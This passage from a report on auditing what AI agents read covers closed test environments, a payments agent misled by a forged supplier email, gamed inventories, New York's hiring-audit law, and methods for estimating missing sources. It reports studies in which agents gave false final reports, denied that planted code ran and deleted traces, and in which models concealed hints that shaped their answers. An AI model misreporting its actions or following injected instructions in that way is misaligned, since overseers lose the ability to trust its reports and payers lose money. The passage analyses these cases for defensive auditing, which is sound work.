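Restricting a model to a closed environment makes record-keeping easier. The people who build the environment know what they put into it, so they can list all its sources before the run. If a page is not on the list, the model did not read it. SBOMs are useful because they allow this kind of inference, which fails for an agent with access to the whole web. The environment also contains a copy of every page, so testers have their snapshots in advance and can repeat a run under the same conditions. It also prevents a model's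 false submissions, such as a murder tip sent to a copy of a police website, from reaching real people.

All of this depends on whether the environment is closed. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own records, everyone involved, including the model, was supposed to be working with a simulation. A restriction therefore needs the same regular test as a source register, in which someone tries to open a page that should be blocked. Testers can also search the transcripts for public addresses afterwards, as Anthropic did.

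Testing offline also makes some problems harder to find. A simulated website contains only what its designers thought to include, and they might not have thought of a form for murder tips. The randomly chosen live pages presented the model with this situation, which the instructions did not cover. Testers can now add such forms to their simulations, but they will need another way to find the next unexpected situation.

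Companies that use agents for everyday work can't restrict them as freely. An AI travel agent that can't look at hotels' current prices is of little use, and a customer-service agent has to read what customers write. The payments agent falls somewhere in between. In the earlier example, 40 of the 370 items it read in a month were web pages. Blocking the web would shorten the list by about 11%, but the agent could no longer compare a new account number with the supplier's website. It would also still receive the forged notice, which arrived by email.

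The manufacturer can't block the inbox, since the invoices arrive there. It can, however, limit what the inbox may decide.

| Restriction | What the manufacturer would gain | What it would lose or still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block the web | 40 fewer items to record each month, and no hacked websites | The comparison with the supplier's site; a forged email still works |
| Allow only the sites of listed suppliers | A short list of sites, with an owner for each | A fraudster can still alter one of those sites |
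| Erase the memory store after every run | No false notes left over from earlier invoices | The correct old account number, which might have revealed the fraud |
| Take account numbers only from a list that employees maintain | No email or web page can redirect a payment by itself | Employees have to enter each new supplier and confirm every change |

The last option would have been the most likely to save the 4,200 euros. The agent could still read the inbox and the web, but the payment tool would refuse any account not on the employees' list. The list would then be the most important source to protect, and the manufacturer can inventory it well because it is short, changes slowly and has known authors. The manufacturer would still want a log of the emails, since an employee who receives a request to change an account needs to know which message it came from before phoning.

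## How inventories can be gamed, and how omissions are found

Most of the inventory errors described so far were unintentional. Tools missed libraries, and employees forgot to update lists. But once 4,200 euros are missing, the people who keep the records have a stake in what they show. The manufacturer can argue that the supplier should bear the loss if the manufacturer's log shows that the false account number was on the supplier's own website, but that argument fails if the number came only from the forged email.

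Vendors can also distort the record, because they control many of the items an inventory lists, such as the payment tool and the language model, and can change them without telling anyone. An agent asked what it read may give a wrong answer, whether or not it has a motive to mislead.

### How an organization can leave things out

An organization can hide what its agents read without writing anything false. It can list "the web" as a source, which covers every page on the internet, so an auditor cannot prove the entry wrong. It can also define "agent" narrowly enough to leave some agents out. If company policy requires a register for every agent that "acts autonomously", the accounts department could omit its payments agent because a clerk approves each batch of payments, even if the clerk has never rejected one.

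An author can also mark a fact as unknown when the company is withholding it. CISA wants authors to use separate labels for the two cases, but a reader sees only the label. Authors may be tempted to label a withheld fact "unknown" to avoid questions, because CISA expects them to let recipients ask about security information they have redacted.

Some reasons for secrecy are legitimate. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, found that companies fear a published SBOM would show attackers where to strike. A fraudster could likewise use a public register for the payments agent to find out which inbox to write to. The review also describes a conflict of interest, because vendors pay to make and protect the list while their customers bear the risk of flawed software.

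It is unclear how often companies falsify SBOMs. Only two of the 40 studies in the review mention tampering, such as deleting a component to hide a flaw, and the review describes it as a danger without counting cases.

### What happened under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence because several groups have checked how employers responded to it. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post a summary online and notify candidates.

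For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

We cannot conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law might therefore cover only one of two employers that use the same software, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible reasons why a search might find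 nothing. The table adds how each would affect whether the employer broke the law, and what the equivalent would be for a company's register of agents.

| Why a search finds nothing | Would it be a breach? | The same gap in a register of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such software | No | The department has no agent |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software | The department doesn't know that it has to register agents |
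| It has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it is wrong | The department calls its agent a "workflow tool" |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the software in the meantime | The entry is waiting for approval |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes | The department has a list but won't show it |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not for the notice; the audit must still be online | The department sends its list only to customers |
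| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Arguably, since the law requires a conspicuous place | The list is in a folder that the auditor doesn't know about |

The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but not those in breach, because they did not know how many the law covered. They wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its software was not covered.

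The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The audits that employers published may be unrepresentative. They report impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The researchers could not prove that employers were holding back bad results, but the published figures are what one would expect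 if they were.

A later search found more audits, but still few. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

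The city's own checks were also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of them. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Because the department relied on complaints to find violations, a low number of complaints was poor evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

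Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The posted audits were counted before this, when employers had little reason to fear the law. The city has a similar problem with its own software because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

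*Null Compliance* recommends defining the law's scope by what the software does, so that the law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking. The manufacturer could do the same by requiring a register entry for every program that gives outside text to a language model and can then send money, messages or files. It would no longer matter whether a clerk approves the payments, and anyone who found an unlisted program of this kind could show that the register was incomplete.

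### When the name stays the same

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year, so this was not necessarily an attempt to hide anything, but a reader who followed a link saved in 2023 might see figures from 2024. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they saved it, and they had to drop it from their data.

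Vendors can do the same with tools and models. Friedman and Leiserson warn that a model's name may not be unique and that organizations reuse and shorten names, so a name alone should not identify a model. A vendor that replaces the model behind an existing name keeps its customers' programs working and avoids explaining the change. The new model may be better, or just cheaper to run. Either way, the manufacturer's inventory would look the same before and after the change.

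A hash reveals such a change in a tool description or a web page. The manufacturer can't hash a model that runs on the vendor's computers, but it can require the vendor to announce changes and run the same test invoices itself every week. A sudden shift in the results would be a reason to ask questions, though a model could change in ways those invoices don't reveal.

### What agents report about their own reading

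Several experiments show why an agent's own list of its sources can't replace a log that the agent does not write. Asking for the list would take less work than building a log, and the list might be useful as a summary.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested coding agents in projects where a planted file had the same name as a library, so a program might run the planted code by mistake. In 46 of the trials where the code ran, the agent showed at some point that it was aware of a risk. Only 13 final reports mentioned the problem, and three of those denied that the code had run, although independent file-system records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. The files left at the end were also unreliable evidence, because agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the traces. The researchers could tell what had happened only by matching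 the agents' commands with the history of the files.

Such errors also occur in everyday use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Because this is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions, it does not show how often agents' reports are wrong. Most of the episodes made extra work for developers and reduced their trust but did no lasting damage, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which treats an agent's plan, report and log of tool calls as three separate records.

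Models' reports of what influenced them are even less reliable than their reports of what they did. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a suggested wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning they wrote before answering but in only 28.6% of the answers that a user would see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed such a hint. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%.

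The forged email could affect the payments agent in the same way as a hint. The agent might reason about the email at length and then tell the clerk only that it had checked the supplier's website. Its reasoning would then be a better record than its answer, if the vendor makes it available. Even the reasoning may omit a source, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such an omission doesn't necessarily make the reasoning unfaithful. The dispute hardly matters for an access log, because the surrounding program can record that the email reached the model without relying on the model's own account.

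All of this can happen without the agent wanting to deceive. The agents in the study of overclaiming were not pressured to lie or instructed to hide anything. Comparing each report with the log would therefore help the manufacturer more than punishing false reports.

### Checks and their limits

Five checks address most of these weaknesses, and each has its own blind spot.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
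|---|---|---|
| The author signs each entry | Who vouched for the entry, and whether anyone changed it afterwards | Whether the entry was true when the author signed it |
| The program hashes each text when the agent reads it | Whether a vendor or website later changed the text behind the same name | What the change was, unless someone kept a copy |
| A party other than the agent's operator keeps the log | Whether the operator deleted or rewrote an entry | Anything that the operator's program never sent to that party |
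| An auditor compares the log with network records | Websites that the agent's computer contacted but the log omits | Files and memories already on the computer, and usually the text of a page |
| An auditor plants test items | Types of source that the log misses | Types of source that the auditor didn't test |

A signature is the easiest to add, though O'Donoghue and colleagues report that few companies sign their SBOMs. Signatures are most useful together with an outside log. If a manufacturer sends each signed entry to another company within seconds, the manufacturer can't wait to see whether a payment goes wrong before deciding what the entry should contain. *Pramana* (2026) makes a related proposal that hiring software attach evidence to each claim about a candidate when it makes the claim, so that auditors don't have to reconstruct the scores from logs later.

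The outside party must also be free to disclose what it knows. Local Law 144 requires auditors with no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still decides whether to post the result. If the manufacturer's log-keeper needs permission to show the log to the supplier, the manufacturer can withhold an inconvenient log without altering it. The contract with the log-keeper should therefore let either side of a dispute see the relevant entries.

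Network records take more work to interpret. The manufacturer's firewall keeps a list of the sites the company's computers contacted. If the list shows a visit to a supplier's site at 10:04 and the agent's log has no entry for that time, someone should find out why. But a single page loads many images and scripts, so most requests will have no matching log entry, and comparing whole sites makes more sense than comparing individual requests. If a vendor's service fetches the page or answers from a stored copy, the firewall will have no record of a visit to the site.

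Test items provide a number. An auditor could send the payments agent 20 harmless emails and then look for all 20 in the log. If the log really missed 5% of emails at random, the chance that it would still contain every test email is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

So a perfect score on 20 emails is weak evidence. With 60 emails, the chance that a log that misses 5% of emails gets a perfect score falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor would need a separate set of test items for web pages, memories and each other type of source. The people who run the log should not know which items are tests, because they may take more care with those than with the rest.

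### Estimating what neither list contains

Comparing two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many sources both missed. Suppose a company's source register lists 300 sources and an independent log shows 400, with 240 in both.

share of the log's sources that the register lists = 240 ÷ 400 = 60%

estimated total = 300 × 400 ÷ 240 = 500

register's coverage = 300 ÷ 500 = 60%

If the register lists 60% of the sources in the log, it probably lists about 60% of all sources. Its 300 entries would then be 60% of about 500 sources. The two lists together contain 300 + 400 − 240 = 460 different sources, so about 40 are in neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

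The method assumes that the two lists miss sources independently, meaning that a source missing from the register is no more likely than any other to be missing from the log. Suppose the company's agents also read 100 old documents that neither list could have included, because nobody knew the agents had access to them. The three counts and the estimate of 500 sources would stay the same, but the true total would be 600, and the register would cover only 50% of them.

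The estimate can be too low even if no source is completely hidden. In the next example, each list contains 90% of the well-known sources but only 20% of the obscure ones. Within each group, the two lists miss sources independently.

| Sources | True number | In the register | In the log | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 | 200 |
| Obscure | 400 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 400 |
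| All, counted together | 600 | 260 | 260 | 178 | 380 |

Counting all the sources together gives an estimate of 380, which is too low because the sources found on both lists are mostly the easy ones to find. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct 600. An auditor should therefore make separate estimates for inboxes, websites, document folders and memory stores, although this won't help with sources hidden from both lists.

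Searches for New York's bias audits show how easily two lists can miss the same items. The search for *Null Compliance* had found 19 reports a month after the law took effect, and they were largely the same ones that other people later collected. People who search the same public websites are likely to overlook the same obscure pages, so the formula, which treats a large overlap as a sign that hardly any reports are missing, can give too low an estimate. The later study found two more reports only because its researchers wrote to employers.

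Other errors push the estimate up. If the lists use different names for 20 of the 240 shared sources, an auditor will find only 220 matches and estimate a total of 545. The register may also contain sources that no agent read. If that were true of all 60 sources that appear only in the register, the estimated total would fall to 400. The register's coverage would still be 240 ÷ 400 = 60%, since coverage counts only sources that an agent read. An auditor can therefore put more trust in the 60% than in the total, provided the log is a fair sample of what the agents read.

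### False assurance or a trail of evidence

An inventory that is easy to game could be worse than none. O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that relying on an SBOM without checking its coverage and age can create a false sense of security. This risk is probably greater for agents, because their inventories are harder to check. If the finance director saw a neat register with a signature on every entry, he might stop requiring clerks to phone suppliers about changed accounts. Without the register, he might have kept the phone call, which would have saved the 4,200 euros.

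The main reply is that a signed false entry is itself evidence. Suppose the manufacturer signs a statement that its agent read no email about the supplier's account, and the log-keeper's copy proves otherwise. The supplier can then show a court the signed statement, which would not exist if the manufacturer had kept no records. Penalties short of a lawsuit are also possible, since CISA says that customers may consider an author's errors when they assess risk.

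The legal penalties that Friedman and Leiserson rely on work only if the requirements are clear. They warn that companies have little incentive to collect good data if they only have to vouch for something vague. They point to a US rule under which government contractors must certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies. Finding a single such component could prove the certificate false. A register that lists only "the web" is too vague for any discovery to disprove.

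Liability can also discourage disclosure. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased software, but an employer that posts a ratio below 0.8 may be handing evidence to a federal agency or a rejected applicant's lawyer. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may advise employers to post nothing. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and the audit is still available only because other people had saved a copy.

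The reply is therefore convincing for specific statements that someone else can check, but not for vague or missing entries. A company that never registers its agent has signed nothing false. To close this gap, a contract has to penalize companies for withholding information. For example, the supplier's contract could say that if a payment goes astray, the manufacturer must produce the agent's log for that payment within ten days or bear the loss. The manufacturer would then gain nothing by deleting the log, and a record that showed the false number on the supplier's website would save it 4,200 euros.
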